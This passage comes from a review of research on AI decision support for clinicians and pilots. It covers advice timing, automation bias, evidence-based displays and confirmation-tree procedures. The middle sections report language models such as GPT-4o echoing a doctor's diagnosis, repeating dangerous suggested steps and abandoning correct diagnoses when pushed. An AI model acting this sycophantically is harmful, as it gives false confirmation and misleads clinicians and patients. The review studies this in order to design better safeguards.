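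The share of visits in which the AI raised a red warning at the first check also fell over time in the AI group, from 45% to 35%, while it held steady in the other group. Part of the benefit therefore came from clinicians learning to avoid mistakes rather than changing their minds. The additional work made visits longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes with the AI and 13.0 without it.

A largely different team then ran a trial of nearly the same tool in 16 Penda clinics, with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published the results in 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. An expert panel reviewed 2,000 visits and again found better decisions in the AI group. The odds of an appropriate diagnosis and of an appropriate treatment plan were both about 1.7 times as high as in the comparison group.

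The panel also examined 1,000 red alerts and the clinicians' responses to them. It rated 92% of the alerts as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. They made some change in more than three-quarters of cases, far more often than most of the clinicians in the experiments. But the panel considered their response unjustified in 71.6% of cases. That is about three times the share in which they rejected the advice outright, so many of the partial changes must have fallen short of what the panel thought the patient needed.

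Agweyu and colleagues introduced no new incentives to follow the AI, but Penda already had regular audits, peer review and performance feedback, and many of its clinicians had used the tool for months. The trial is therefore only weak evidence that coaching and rankings are unnecessary. It also measured revision differently from the earlier study, so the two rates are not comparable.

Better decisions did not clearly benefit patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were lower in the AI group, but the difference could be due to chance (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, which is a large effect to expect in primary care, where most patients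 recover whatever the clinician does. They estimate that the true effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

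## Does it help to give AI input while the expert is still forming hypotheses?

The AI at Penda Health commented during the visit, but each comment responded to something the clinician had just written. Some researchers want the AI to give input earlier, when the clinician knows why the patient has come but has not settled on a diagnosis. The AI could then suggest possibilities to consider or information to collect without contradicting a conclusion the clinician has reached.

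Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues (2014) explain in *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs* that doctors think of a few possible causes within seconds, and that these first ideas determine what they ask and how they interpret the answers. Suppose a woman has abdominal pain and her doctor thinks of irritable bowel syndrome. The doctor may ask about diet and stress but not about a family history of ovarian cancer. If the doctor then enters the answers into a diagnostic program, the program is unlikely to suggest cancer. Late advice can therefore fail even if the doctor is willing to listen, because its quality depends on what the doctor chose to find out.

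Doctors also have to notice that they need help. Kostopoulou and colleagues cite a trial of Isabel, a diagnostic program that junior doctors in children's clinics could consult when they wished. The doctors sought and read its advice only about 2% of the time. A list that appears automatically at the start of a visit avoids this problem.

### Lists of possible diagnoses for family doctors

Kostopoulou and colleagues tested early and late suggestions in a randomised trial with 297 family doctors in England. Each doctor diagnosed nine simulated patients with chest pain, abdominal pain or breathlessness. Each case had one correct diagnosis, but a more common condition could explain some of the symptoms. The doctors read a short description, then asked for more information. A researcher on the phone chose the answers, which appeared on the doctor's screen.

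The early group saw a list of possible diagnoses before asking any questions. The list had 17 on average, in random order, and stayed on the screen for at least 20 seconds. The late group first gave a diagnosis and a management plan, then saw the diagnoses that their questions had not ruled out. They could then ask more questions and change their answers. A control group saw no suggestions.

| Group | When the suggestions appeared | Correct diagnoses | 95% confidence interval |
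|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Never | 63% | 60–67% |
| Early | Before the doctor asked any questions | 69% | 66–73% |
| Late | After a provisional diagnosis | 65% | 62–70% |

The early group's odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.31 times the control group's (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.66). The late group's odds were 1.10 times the control group's, a difference that chance could explain (0.88 to 1.37). The early group did not ask detectably more questions or take detectably longer, and the early list seemed to help experienced and inexperienced doctors alike.

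This is some of the most direct evidence that the same kind of help does more before a judgment than after it, but it is weaker than it looks. Kostopoulou and colleagues compared the early and late groups with the control group but did not report a test comparing them with each other. The published confidence intervals suggest that chance could explain the four-point gap between the early and late groups. The two groups also saw different lists, because the late list left out whatever the doctor had already ruled out.

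Doctors who saw the early list got 31% of cases wrong, compared with 37% in the control group, even though the correct diagnosis was on every list. A reminder of the right answer was therefore not enough to prevent most of the errors. Doctors may have skimmed the list, or considered the correct diagnosis and rejected it.

Late advice was not always much less useful in older studies. Kostopoulou and colleagues describe an evaluation of two earlier programs, Iliad and QMR, in which 144 internists diagnosed nine difficult cases unaided and then with a program's help. Accuracy rose from 46.4% to 50.8%. That gain of 4.4 points is not far below the six points from the early list, but the two studies scored answers differently. The internists could name up to six diagnoses, and their answer counted as correct if any one of them was right.

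In *Diagnostic accuracy of GPs when using an early-intervention decision support system* (2017), Kostopoulou, Porat and colleagues built the early list into software that family doctors already used for patient records. They tested it with 34 doctors in a mock consulting room, with actors playing the patients. Each doctor saw six patients with the usual software and, on a later day, six others with the new tool.

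When the doctor entered the reason for the visit, the tool listed possible diagnoses, grouped by how common they were. The doctor could open a diagnosis to see its typical symptoms and mark each as present or absent. The tool reordered the list as the doctor marked symptoms, so it supported the whole consultation, not only the start.

Doctors diagnosed 49.5% of patients correctly without the tool and 58.3% with it (odds ratio 1.41, 95% confidence interval 1.13 to 1.77). They chose appropriate management for 59% of patients without the tool and 66% with it. Consultations with the tool lasted about 40 seconds longer and doctors ordered slightly more tests, but chance could explain both differences. The actors were equally satisfied with and without the tool.

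Because the tool always came second, some of the gain could be due to practice. The researchers looked for improvement within each session, found none that was statistically significant, and credited the tool. But by their best estimates, the odds of a correct diagnosis rose 10% with each successive patient in the first session and 13% in the second. If that trend was real and carried over from one day to the next, it could account for the entire gain.

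The simulation also had no group that received the list late, so it cannot show that timing was the reason for any benefit. Most doctors had previously written their notes only after the patient left. With the tool, they coded an average of 12.4 symptoms and signs, up from 1.6. Working through symptoms systematically may have helped by itself.

### When a list confirms the first guess

Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues (2022), in *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning*, studied how early lists help. They expected a list of alternatives to make doctors less certain of their first idea and so more willing to change it. In their first experiment, 194 family doctors read short descriptions of two patients. For each, they typed a diagnosis and rated their certainty, then read further information that fitted both that diagnosis and others. For one patient, they saw a list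 of suggestions before the further information.

Doctors changed their diagnosis in 50.0% of cases with suggestions and 46.9% without. The difference was not statistically significant (odds ratio 1.20, 95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.80). The interval includes both a worthwhile benefit and a modest reduction in revisions.

The doctors saw these suggestions before they had all the information but after they had typed a diagnosis, so in that respect they were closer to the late group in the 2014 trial than to the early one. Kourtidis and colleagues acknowledge that asking for a diagnosis and a certainty rating may have made doctors less willing to change their diagnosis. If so, the result fits the idea that suggestions must arrive before the doctor commits to an answer. But the tasks were also much shorter and less realistic than those in the earlier studies, which could equally explain the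 difference.

A second experiment, with 248 doctors, used a shorter list of 12 suggestions and let doctors choose which further information to see. The researchers had written this information to be neutral. Doctors who had seen the list rated this information as more supportive of their own first diagnosis, the opposite of what the researchers expected. They also changed their diagnosis slightly less often, in 15% of cases compared with 19% without the list, though chance could explain that difference.

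This was probably because the doctor's own diagnosis usually appeared on the list, where it may have looked like confirmation. In a third experiment, Kourtidis and colleagues therefore removed the most likely diagnosis from the list and asked a new group of doctors to consider the remaining possibilities as well. They compared only doctors whose first diagnosis was the expected one.

| Suggestions | Doctors who changed their diagnosis |
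|---|---|
| None | 18.0% |
| List that included the doctor's own diagnosis | 9.4% |
| List without the doctor's own diagnosis | 18.9% |

Removing the doctors' first diagnosis from the list doubled the rate at which they changed their minds, but only brought it back to the level of doctors who had seen no list. Listing alternatives was therefore not enough to make doctors more likely to change their first diagnosis, and including that diagnosis in the list seems to have made them more likely to keep it. These experiments cannot show whether the doctors should have changed their minds, because the cases had no definite correct diagnosis.

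Participants' certainty was a better predictor of revision than the list was. Each extra point of certainty on a ten-point scale reduced the odds of a change by about 20% in the first experiment and about 32% in the second. Confident clinicians also revised less in the studies of skin lesions.

All of these tools were simple lists rather than current AI. Researchers compiled them in advance from older diagnostic programs and the judgment of family doctors, and they covered only a few complaints. A language model could read the notes, list possible diagnoses for almost any patient and give reasons for each, but its mistakes might also be more persuasive. The trial of a GPT-4 assistant tested a more recent system at the start of a case, but physicians saw the assistant's own suggested diagnoses and next steps, which are closer to a verdict than to a list of things to rule out.

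### Evidence and options in place of a verdict

Other designs are meant to help people reason without giving them an answer. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (*Beyond Recommendations*, 2024) distinguish forward reasoning, which goes from the facts of a case to a conclusion, from backward reasoning, which starts with a recommended conclusion and checks whether the facts fit. They argue that an AI recommendation encourages people to reason backward. Asking people to answer before they see the recommendation avoids this, but leaves them without help while they form their answer.

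Miller's "evaluative AI", proposed in 2023, addresses that gap. The expert considers several hypotheses, and the AI helps evaluate them, for example by setting out the evidence for and against each, instead of recommending one. This support is available throughout the decision, so the expert can examine an idea before committing to it. Zhang and colleagues classify evaluative AI as a conceptual proposal and note that few researchers have tested such designs against ordinary recommendations.

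Zhang and colleagues describe a simple working example from pathology. A system by Lindvall and others directs the pathologist to regions of a tissue image that may contain a tumour, without showing the AI's classification or confidence. The developers set it to flag generously, so if the pathologist finds no tumour in the flagged regions, the rest of the image is probably clear too. The AI helps with the search, while the pathologist judges what each region shows. This works only if the system rarely misses a tumour, because the pathologist may look less carefully at regions it doesn't flag.

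#### Suggesting which test to order

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is a harder problem because doctors must often act before the decisive test results arrive. For *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* (2023), Zhang, Yu and colleagues interviewed six clinicians who had used a common sepsis alert, which shows a risk score and warns when it is high. The clinicians found the alert unhelpful and felt it competed with them. The researchers then built a prototype, SepsisLab, to help with the steps before the diagnosis.

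SepsisLab shows how a patient's risk has changed and how it may develop over the next four hours, with a shaded band for uncertainty. It also lists up to five missing laboratory tests that would narrow the band most. The clinician can select a test and see the expected effect on the forecast before ordering it.

To rank the tests, the system fills in the missing results many times with plausible values and measures how much the predicted risk varies. It then repeats the exercise as if it knew the result of one test:

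expected benefit of a test = current uncertainty − average uncertainty if its result were known

Suppose the AI's current uncertainty is 20 percentage points. If a lactate test would reduce it to 12 and a white blood cell count would reduce it to 16, the system ranks lactate first. But the clinician's uncertainty may differ from the AI's, so a test could greatly improve the forecast without giving an experienced doctor any information that would change the treatment.

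In tests on past hospital records, the model with no laboratory values gave a patient who developed sepsis a higher score than one who did not 79% of the time. This rose to 89% when the model could select 9.6% of the values, almost as high as the 90% it reached with all of them. The result shows that the AI chose informative tests for its own predictions, but it doesn't show whether doctors made better diagnoses with it.

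The evaluation with clinicians was much smaller. The same six people each tried the prototype for about half an hour, using data from ten past patients. All of them liked the test suggestions, and some said the AI now felt less like a rival. But they had helped to shape the design, and nobody measured their accuracy. One responded to the suggested tests cooperatively but with little scrutiny, saying "you got it, buddy, I will order those labs". SepsisLab also shows a risk score from the start, so clinicians still see the AI's opinion early in the decision.

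#### Separate cues for treatment decisions

In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026) broke AI support for sepsis treatment into eight kinds of information and observed how each influenced doctors. Two showed which of the patient's features were typical or unusual compared with similar past patients. Two concerned risk, overall or under different treatments. Two showed what other doctors had done, one giving how often they took an action and the other whether most had agreed on a plan. The last two were the mere mention of a treatment and an outright recommendation.

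The researchers watched six intensive care teams on their rounds, then asked 25 doctors in advanced training to think aloud about four real, complicated cases. Each doctor had a different AI display for each of three cases and none for the fourth. They could look at the display at any point while reviewing the patient.

An AI can influence a decision without recommending anything, just by mentioning an option. For one patient, every display referred in some way to diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid. Of the 19 doctors who saw a display, 12 considered starting diuretics, and nine of those 12 started them. Only one of the six doctors without AI considered it.

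Unusual features worked differently. One display listed a patient's history of heart valve disease, although a recent scan showed no current problem. Four of the five doctors who saw this spent extra time looking for evidence to resolve the contradiction. From that evidence, they concluded that her heart could tolerate more fluid, the opposite of what her history might suggest.

Seeing what colleagues had done could also make doctors doubt their own plans. Four times, a doctor dropped a plan after seeing that few others had chosen it for similar patients. This could correct an eccentric decision, but it could also discourage a good one, because common practice is not always best. Sivaraman and colleagues did not determine which decisions were right, and only five or six doctors saw each display for each case, so the study could describe patterns but not measure them precisely.

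Not all doctors wanted this help at the beginning. Some said they would find the unusual features useful only after they had looked at the patient themselves. Others were open to a prompt when a patient failed to improve and they needed to reconsider. Doctors also complained when the AI suggested options they considered irrelevant. Experts may therefore resist early support too, if they don't yet think they need it.

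#### Continuous hints for pilots

Pilots face a similar choice when they must divert to another airport. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang and colleagues tested support given early in this decision with 32 professional pilots in a flight simulator. The pilots worked through an engine failure, a passenger's heart attack and the closure of the destination airport. Each used one of four versions of a system that displayed runways, weather and remaining fuel for nearby airports.

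In the last scenario, a power cut had closed Hamburg airport. The recommendation system favoured Hanover, an obvious alternative, but did not account for the other aircraft that would divert there. The researchers counted how many pilots chose Hanover without considering this extra traffic.

| System | What pilots saw | Chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Airport data, after the emergency began | 1 of 8 |
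| Recommendations | Up to three recommended airports, after the emergency began | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous support | Highlighted limitations at each airport, throughout the flight | 4 of 8 |
| Combined | Highlights during normal flight, then recommendations | 3 of 8 |

Only the recommendation group did significantly worse than the baseline group. With eight pilots in each group, the difference between six and four, or six and three, could easily be due to chance. The study gives stronger evidence that recommendations can mislead pilots than that continuous hints protect them.

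After the heart attack, pilots who used the combined system decided 82 seconds faster on average than pilots who had only recommendations, although the evidence for this difference is weak (p = 0.07). Zhang and colleagues explain that many in the combined group had already worked out where they would land in an urgent case, so they could use the recommendation to confirm their plan, while the other group had to check the recommendation from scratch. This advantage disappeared when Hamburg closed, because pilots had mostly prepared for emergencies that required a quick landing.

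The combined design resembles a second-opinion workflow, except that pilots also get help while forming their own plan. Some pilots said it was like good practice between crew members to withhold the AI's recommendation until they had decided. If a captain names an airport first, the first officer is likely to agree, and the crew loses an independent check.

Even the hints could sway pilots. The system marked slightly wet runways in red at several airports, including Berlin. Pilots knew these runways were safe, but many found the colour hard to ignore, and one said it had made him look more towards Hanover. Pilots who saw the same runway data without highlights thought little of it. Whoever decides what to highlight has already made part of the judgment, even if the system never recommends an airport.

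### How early input can bias the search for evidence

The main objection to early input is that an expert who sees it first may look in fewer places, ask fewer questions or try fewer alternatives. The expert may then lack the information needed to detect a mistake.

An eye-tracking study found signs of this among radiologists reading mammograms. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, reports that Taib and colleagues compared readings with and without AI on 60 cases, including 14 in which the AI had missed a cancer and 14 in which it had raised a false alarm. Of the cancers the AI missed, unaided radiologists detected 71%, while those with AI detected only 39%.

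With AI, the radiologists' eyes also paused slightly less often on these images, 0.44 times per second instead of 0.47. The researchers think the radiologists searched less thoroughly when the AI did not mark the right area. But a 6% drop seems small compared with such a large fall in detection. Radiologists may also have looked at the cancer and been reassured because the AI had not marked it. That problem would need a different remedy from making them search longer.

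False alarms did less harm. Radiologists with AI correctly cleared 39% of the images in those cases, compared with 21% without it. They seem to have been good at dismissing wrong marks, which, unlike missing ones, gave them a specific place to examine. The AI was wrong on nearly half of the test cases, far more often than a useful screening tool would be, so the study does not show how many cancers radiologists would miss in practice because of such errors. It does show a weakness of giving advice during the reading. Checking with AI afterwards mostly avoids this weakness, because radiologists finish their own search before they know what the AI has marked.

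#### Treating patients according to a wrong label

Early input can also determine which evidence an expert ever sees. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments on this, with 223 physicians in total. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of them as having high sensitivity to a new treatment and half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether that patient recovered.

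The labels were wrong, since both groups responded identically. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the treatment and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered either way, so the treatment was useless. At the end, physicians rated its effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates:

effectiveness = recovery rate with treatment − recovery rate without treatment

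| | "High sensitivity": treated | "High sensitivity": rating | "Low sensitivity": treated | "Low sensitivity": rating | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective treatment | 89% | 69.5 | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless treatment | 78% | 67.6 | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

Physicians followed the labels when deciding whom to treat, which left them with little of the evidence that could have corrected the AI's input. In the first experiment, they treated an average of about 27 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients. They therefore saw what happened without treatment in only about three, far too few to estimate a recovery rate.

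A shortage of comparisons cannot explain the whole error, however. In the second experiment, physicians treated some of the 30 "low sensitivity" patients and left about 19 untreated, which should have given them a reasonable chance to notice that the treatment did nothing. They still rated its effectiveness at 47. People often credit a treatment with recoveries that would have happened anyway, especially when recovery is common, so part of the error would probably have occurred without any AI. The gap of about 20 points between the two groups of patients in each experiment is therefore a cleaner measure of the labels' effect.

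Physicians also had reasons to trust the labels. They knew nothing about the disease, had no other information about the patients, and could easily have assumed that someone had validated the system. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to it may have been sensible at first, but argue that the physicians should have noticed the recoveries when they rated the treatment. No group saw the labels late or not at all, so the experiments show that early labels can mislead, but not how much a later label would have helped. Only the first experiment measured physicians' general attitudes to AI and their trust in this system, and neither predicted how closely they followed it.

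#### Do explanations protect the expert?

Designs that offer evidence instead of a verdict assume that experts can tell good evidence from bad. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) give a reason to doubt this. Across 3,855 diagnostic decisions by 257 medical students, explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right but lowered it by 4.9 points when the AI was wrong. The explanations were equally persuasive in both cases.

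The AI was right 73% of the time, so the average effect was still positive:

0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 ≈ 3.3 percentage points

On these figures, explanations would improve average accuracy as long as the AI was right more than about 44% of the time. Even then, they could cause serious harm if the AI's errors fell mainly on dangerous cases. The students saw a recommendation with each explanation, so we can't tell from this experiment what would happen if the AI presented evidence for several diagnoses without recommending one.

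Practising doctors may be harder to mislead than medical students. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes a study in which physicians' accuracy held steady even when an AI gave bad advice with a convincing rationale. Medical students deferred to the wrong advice more often, and resistance to it increased with clinical experience.

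This seems to conflict with the results of Vinas and colleagues, whose participants were also physicians. The results may differ because experienced doctors can check an explanation of a familiar disease against years of practice, but can't do this for an invented disease. The mammography readers were experienced too, but an unmarked image gave them no explanation to question. No study has compared these situations directly.

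A simple warning may help when experts cannot easily check the AI's input. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified samples by their proportions of dark and light cells, with recommendations from an AI. In the first phase, on the type of sample where the AI's advice was wrong, participants who had read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time made errors at an average rate of 13%. The rate was 20% among those who had read that the AI was right 80% of the time, and 29% among those who had read nothing about its accuracy.

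The first two groups received the same fact in different words, so drawing attention to failure seems to have mattered as well as the number itself. The warning did not make people do worse when the AI was right. But the participants could see the cells and judge for themselves, and all the errors involved one kind of sample. A radiologist who knows that an AI misses some cancers still has to decide which of many unmarked images to examine for longer.

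## Can advice given after a judgment be made to count?

Early advice can steer an expert's search for evidence, so some designers still have the expert judge independently first and change what happens next. They can stop the AI from copying the expert, make disagreements easier to examine, or have someone other than the first expert settle them.

### When the AI copies the expert

A second opinion is useful only if it can differ from the first. Software that reads scans usually works from the image alone, so the radiologist's conclusion cannot affect its answer. A language model reads whatever the doctor types, which may include the doctor's own diagnosis.

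This caused a problem in the trial of the GPT-4 assistant. Everett and colleagues had instructed the assistant to analyse each case before considering the physician's answers, but physicians in the second-opinion group pasted in both together. In a sample of 29 of their cases, the assistant's supposedly independent list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the assistant had seen only the case. For recommended next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. The sample covered only two of the trial's six patients, but the gap in diagnoses is probably too large to be due to chance.

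In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) reran the physicians' answers from that trial with a later model, GPT-4o. The share of the model's lists that included at least three of the physician's diagnoses rose from 8% before it received those diagnoses to 79% afterward.

Their main experiment tested whether such copying affects accuracy. The researchers gave 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* to 21 variants of eight language models, each variant being a model with a particular reasoning setting. Each variant diagnosed the cases alone, then with an expert's reasoning, which listed the correct diagnosis among others and suggested suitable next steps. In a third condition, the researchers removed the correct diagnosis from the list and replaced the next steps with ones an inexperienced doctor might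 propose. They instructed the models not to mimic the clinician.

With the expert's reasoning, the models included the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average, and all 21 variants improved. With the flawed reasoning, they included it 5.4 points less often, and the decline was statistically significant for 14 variants. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed.

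Although the gain is larger than the loss, it matters less to a doctor. The models improved when the clinician's list already contained the correct diagnosis, so repeating it added little. They got worse when the clinician had missed the diagnosis, which is when a second opinion matters most.

The models also repeated dangerous suggestions. Clinicians rated how much harm each flawed next step could do. On average, 32% of the steps that could cause death appeared in at least one of a model's 20 answers to the same case, but only 5% appeared in more than half. A hospital could therefore run the model several times and keep only the steps that recur in most answers. When Lopez and colleagues applied this filter, it kept 73% of the expert's helpful suggestions.

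Adding a statement that the clinician was not confident also helped. For GPT-5, the flawed reasoning had reduced the share of answers with the correct diagnosis from 75.5% to 65.1%, and the statement closed this gap without reducing the benefit of good reasoning. Software could add the statement automatically, including when a doctor is confident but wrong. But the statement did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most harmful steps.

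Newer models still give way to people's mistaken beliefs. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) tested models including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna in conversations where a patient pressed a wrong diagnosis for three turns. On average, the models adopted it as their leading diagnosis 23% of the time. Doctors might influence the models more or less than these patients did.

### Why an echo adds confidence but no information

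Suppose a doctor is right on 800 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases. An AI working alone is right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent of the doctor's. The table compares this AI with one that copies the doctor's answer in half the cases and one that always copies it.

| | Agrees when the doctor is right (800) | Agrees when the doctor is wrong (200) | Chance the doctor is right, given agreement | Doctor's errors that the AI contradicts |
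|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent AI | 720 | 20 | 97% | 180 |
| Copies half the time | 760 | 110 | 87% | 90 |
| Always copies | 800 | 200 | 80% | 0 |

Agreement from the independent AI is strong evidence that the doctor is right, because it agrees much more often when the doctor is right than when the doctor is wrong. An AI that always copies the doctor agrees just as often when the doctor is wrong, so the doctor should stay 80% sure. A doctor who mistakes it for an independent adviser will become 97% sure. Copying also removes the disagreements that could have prompted a correction.

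Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show mathematically that examples chosen to fit a person's hypothesis can mislead even someone who is perfectly rational. If they treat the examples as independent evidence, they become surer of the hypothesis without getting any closer to the truth.

In a test of this idea, 557 people tried to work out the rule behind sets of three numbers, starting with 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers were even. If someone guessed "numbers that increase by two", an agreeable chatbot might offer 8-10-12, which fits both the guess and the rule. Among people who used an ordinary chatbot, 5.9% found the rule, and average confidence rose by 5 points on a 100-point scale. Among those who saw random sets of even numbers, 29.5% found it, and average confidence fell by 57 points. A number puzzle is very different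 from diagnosis, but the experiment shows that an exchange with a chatbot can make people more confident without showing them the evidence they need.

Agreement reached through argument can be equally uninformative. Lopez and colleagues had a simulated clinician argue with each model about its diagnosis. GPT-4o always gave up a wrong diagnosis when the clinician argued for the right one, but it also gave up a right diagnosis 97% of the time when the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one. A doctor who talks GPT-4o into agreeing therefore learns almost nothing about who was right. GPT-5 with reasoning on rarely gave up a right diagnosis (6–7%), but it accepted only 26–28% of valid corrections.

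### Getting the AI's answer first without showing it

The simplest remedy is to have the AI answer before it sees the doctor's opinion. The software can send the AI only the facts of the case, save its answer, and reveal it once the doctor has recorded a provisional judgment, so the two opinions are independent. For models that conform easily, Lopez and colleagues recommend asking the AI first. A written instruction to ignore the doctor's view failed in both of their studies, so it is not a substitute.

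This approach has two weak points. The description of the case may already reflect the doctor's opinion, for example if the doctor asked only about symptoms of the disease they already suspected. The AI may also shift its answer towards the doctor's when it later compares the two, so the screen should still show its original answer. Neither study tested whether doctors make better decisions when the software keeps the AI's answer independent.

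### Putting the disagreement in a table

If an AI gives a doctor a different diagnosis without explaining it, the doctor has to work out why the AI reached it. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI assistant helped with this by producing a synthesis table. Each row named a possible diagnosis, showed whether the doctor, the AI or both had proposed it, and summarised the evidence for and against it. The doctor's ideas therefore received the same scrutiny as the AI's.

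In the second-opinion workflow, physicians saw the table right after the AI's own analysis and then had to keep or revise their answers. They could also question the assistant, but 14 of the 43 did not, and all 14 still changed something. The written comparison and analysis were evidently enough on their own to prompt some revision.

The trial cannot show how much the table contributed, because no group went without it. Physicians in the AI-first group could also call it up after reading the AI's answer. The assistant failed to produce the table in 10% of second-opinion cases, but those cases weren't selected at random, so they aren't a fair comparison.

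Everett and colleagues compare their results with an earlier trial by Goh, Gallo and others, in which physicians used an ordinary version of the model on the same cases and did not improve significantly. Physicians without AI scored about the same in both trials, and so did the AI alone, so Everett and colleagues credit the collaborative design for the gains in their trial. That is plausible, but other differences between the trials could also have helped. In the earlier trial, 32% of participants had never used generative AI before, compared with 8% in the later one. The new assistant also gave more diagnoses and next steps than the physicians had to supply, and the physicians received instructions on how to enter each case.

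The table may also have hidden the copying. If the AI repeats a physician's diagnosis, the table shows that both proposed it, which looks like independent confirmation. In a fair test, researchers would save the AI's independent answer, then randomly assign physicians to see that answer alone or with the table.

Other evidence suggests that drawing attention to disagreement can help. In Liu and Wu's trial, the most accurate group was the physicians who saw reminders of accountability when they and the AI disagreed. But the physician who made the first judgment still had to decide whether to abandon it.

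### Letting a second person settle it

Another approach takes that decision away from the first expert. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested a procedure called the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person judges the case without seeing either answer, and that judgment is final.

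The researchers applied this rule to ten existing datasets containing more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people. Four came from medicine, and the others covered tasks such as spotting fake videos and predicting whether offenders would be arrested again. For each case, they combined the AI's answer with the unaided answers of every possible pair of people, then compared the results with those of people who had received the AI's advice.

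The rule was more accurate in all ten datasets, by an average of 4.5 percentage points. In the medical datasets, the advantage was 1 to 2 points for endoscopists and 3 to 5 points for dermatologists, although two of those four estimates were also consistent with no benefit. The endoscopists had already adopted the AI's answer in about two-thirds of disagreements, which left less unused advice for the rule to recover.

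#### Why a fresh judgment uses more correct advice

When the AI was right, people who disagreed with it adopted its answer 34% of the time. The second person in the confirmation tree, who had not seen the AI's answer, reached the same correct answer 71% of the time, about twice as often.

This does not prove that the first person was stubborn, because people who get a case wrong may be less skilled than average, and a randomly chosen colleague would then often do better anyway. In four of the datasets, some people worked with advice and others without it, so Berger and colleagues had to infer how often people would have changed their minds.

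The second person was worse at rejecting wrong advice. When the first person was right and the AI was wrong, people who received the advice kept their correct answer 80% of the time, but the second person answered correctly only 47% of the time. Cases that mislead an AI are often difficult for people too.

Overall, compared with giving people the advice, the rule did 10.4 points better when the AI was right and 11.9 points worse when it was wrong. The rule therefore does better on average if the AI is right more than about 53% of the time. The AI was right 77% of the time across these datasets.

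#### A worked example

If p is each doctor's accuracy, a is the AI's, and all errors are independent, the accuracy of the confirmation tree is

p × a + p × [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a]

The first term is the share of cases that the first doctor and the AI both get right. The term in brackets is the share where they disagree, and the second doctor gets a fraction p of those right.

In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, doctors are right 80% of the time and an independent AI is right 90% of the time. The first doctor and the AI are both right on 720 cases and both wrong on 20. They disagree on the other 260. The table compares ways of settling those disagreements, and each total includes the 720 cases they both got right.

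| Who decides when they disagree | Correct when only the AI was right (180) | Correct when only the first doctor was right (80) | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first doctor, who ignores the advice | 0 | 80 | 800 |
| The first doctor, at the average rates in the ten datasets | 61 | 64 | 845 |
| A second doctor, with independent errors | 144 | 64 | 928 |
| A second doctor, at the average rates in the ten datasets | 128 | 38 | 886 |
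| The AI | 180 | 0 | 900 |

If errors are independent, the second doctor makes the combination more accurate than the AI alone. At the rates in the datasets, accepting every AI answer would be slightly more accurate than the combination. These rates come from tasks where people and AIs had other levels of accuracy, so the totals are only illustrative, but they show that the result depends heavily on whether people and AI make different mistakes.

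An earlier paper from the same group, *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), reaches a similar conclusion. If people and the AI make nearly the same errors, the procedure cannot outperform both the AI alone and a majority vote of three people. It does best when people and the AI are about equally accurate and share few errors.

The rule's accuracy also depends on who the second person is. When an average performer judged first and a strong performer decided, the rule was 9.7 points more accurate than giving the first person the AI's advice. When a weak performer decided, it was 3.3 points less accurate. Berger and colleagues therefore suggest reserving senior experts for the disagreements. In a dataset of fake hotel reviews, where people were right only 51% of the time, some groups who received the AI's prediction with extra information did better than the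 rule.

#### Rules for numerical estimates

A fixed rule can combine estimates without a second person. In the earlier example, a doctor raised a risk estimate from 20% to only 28% after the AI put it at 60%, which was still below the clinic's 30% threshold for referral. If past cases show that the doctor and the AI are equally accurate and make independent errors, the rule would average the doctor's initial 20% and the AI's 60% to get 40%, and the clinic would refer the patient.

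The rule prevents the doctor from underweighting the advice, but it applies the same weight even when the doctor has a good reason to reject the advice. A hospital would need enough past cases to choose the weight, and would have to recheck the weight whenever the AI changed.

### Adding a colleague's opinion to the AI's

A hospital might instead show the expert a colleague's opinion beside the AI's and leave the final decision to the expert. Lu and colleagues tested this with online workers who judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. The AI was right on 15 of the 20 reviews. Participants saw its answer without first recording their own, so the AI was not giving a second opinion.

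In the first experiment, with 428 people, some participants also saw another worker's judgment. The researchers grouped these other workers by how often they had agreed with the AI. Even opinions from those who usually agreed with it made participants less likely to follow the AI. Over-reliance fell by about 12 percentage points and under-reliance rose by about 6. The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so the net effect on accuracy would have been

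0.25 × 12 − 0.75 × 6 = −1.5 percentage points

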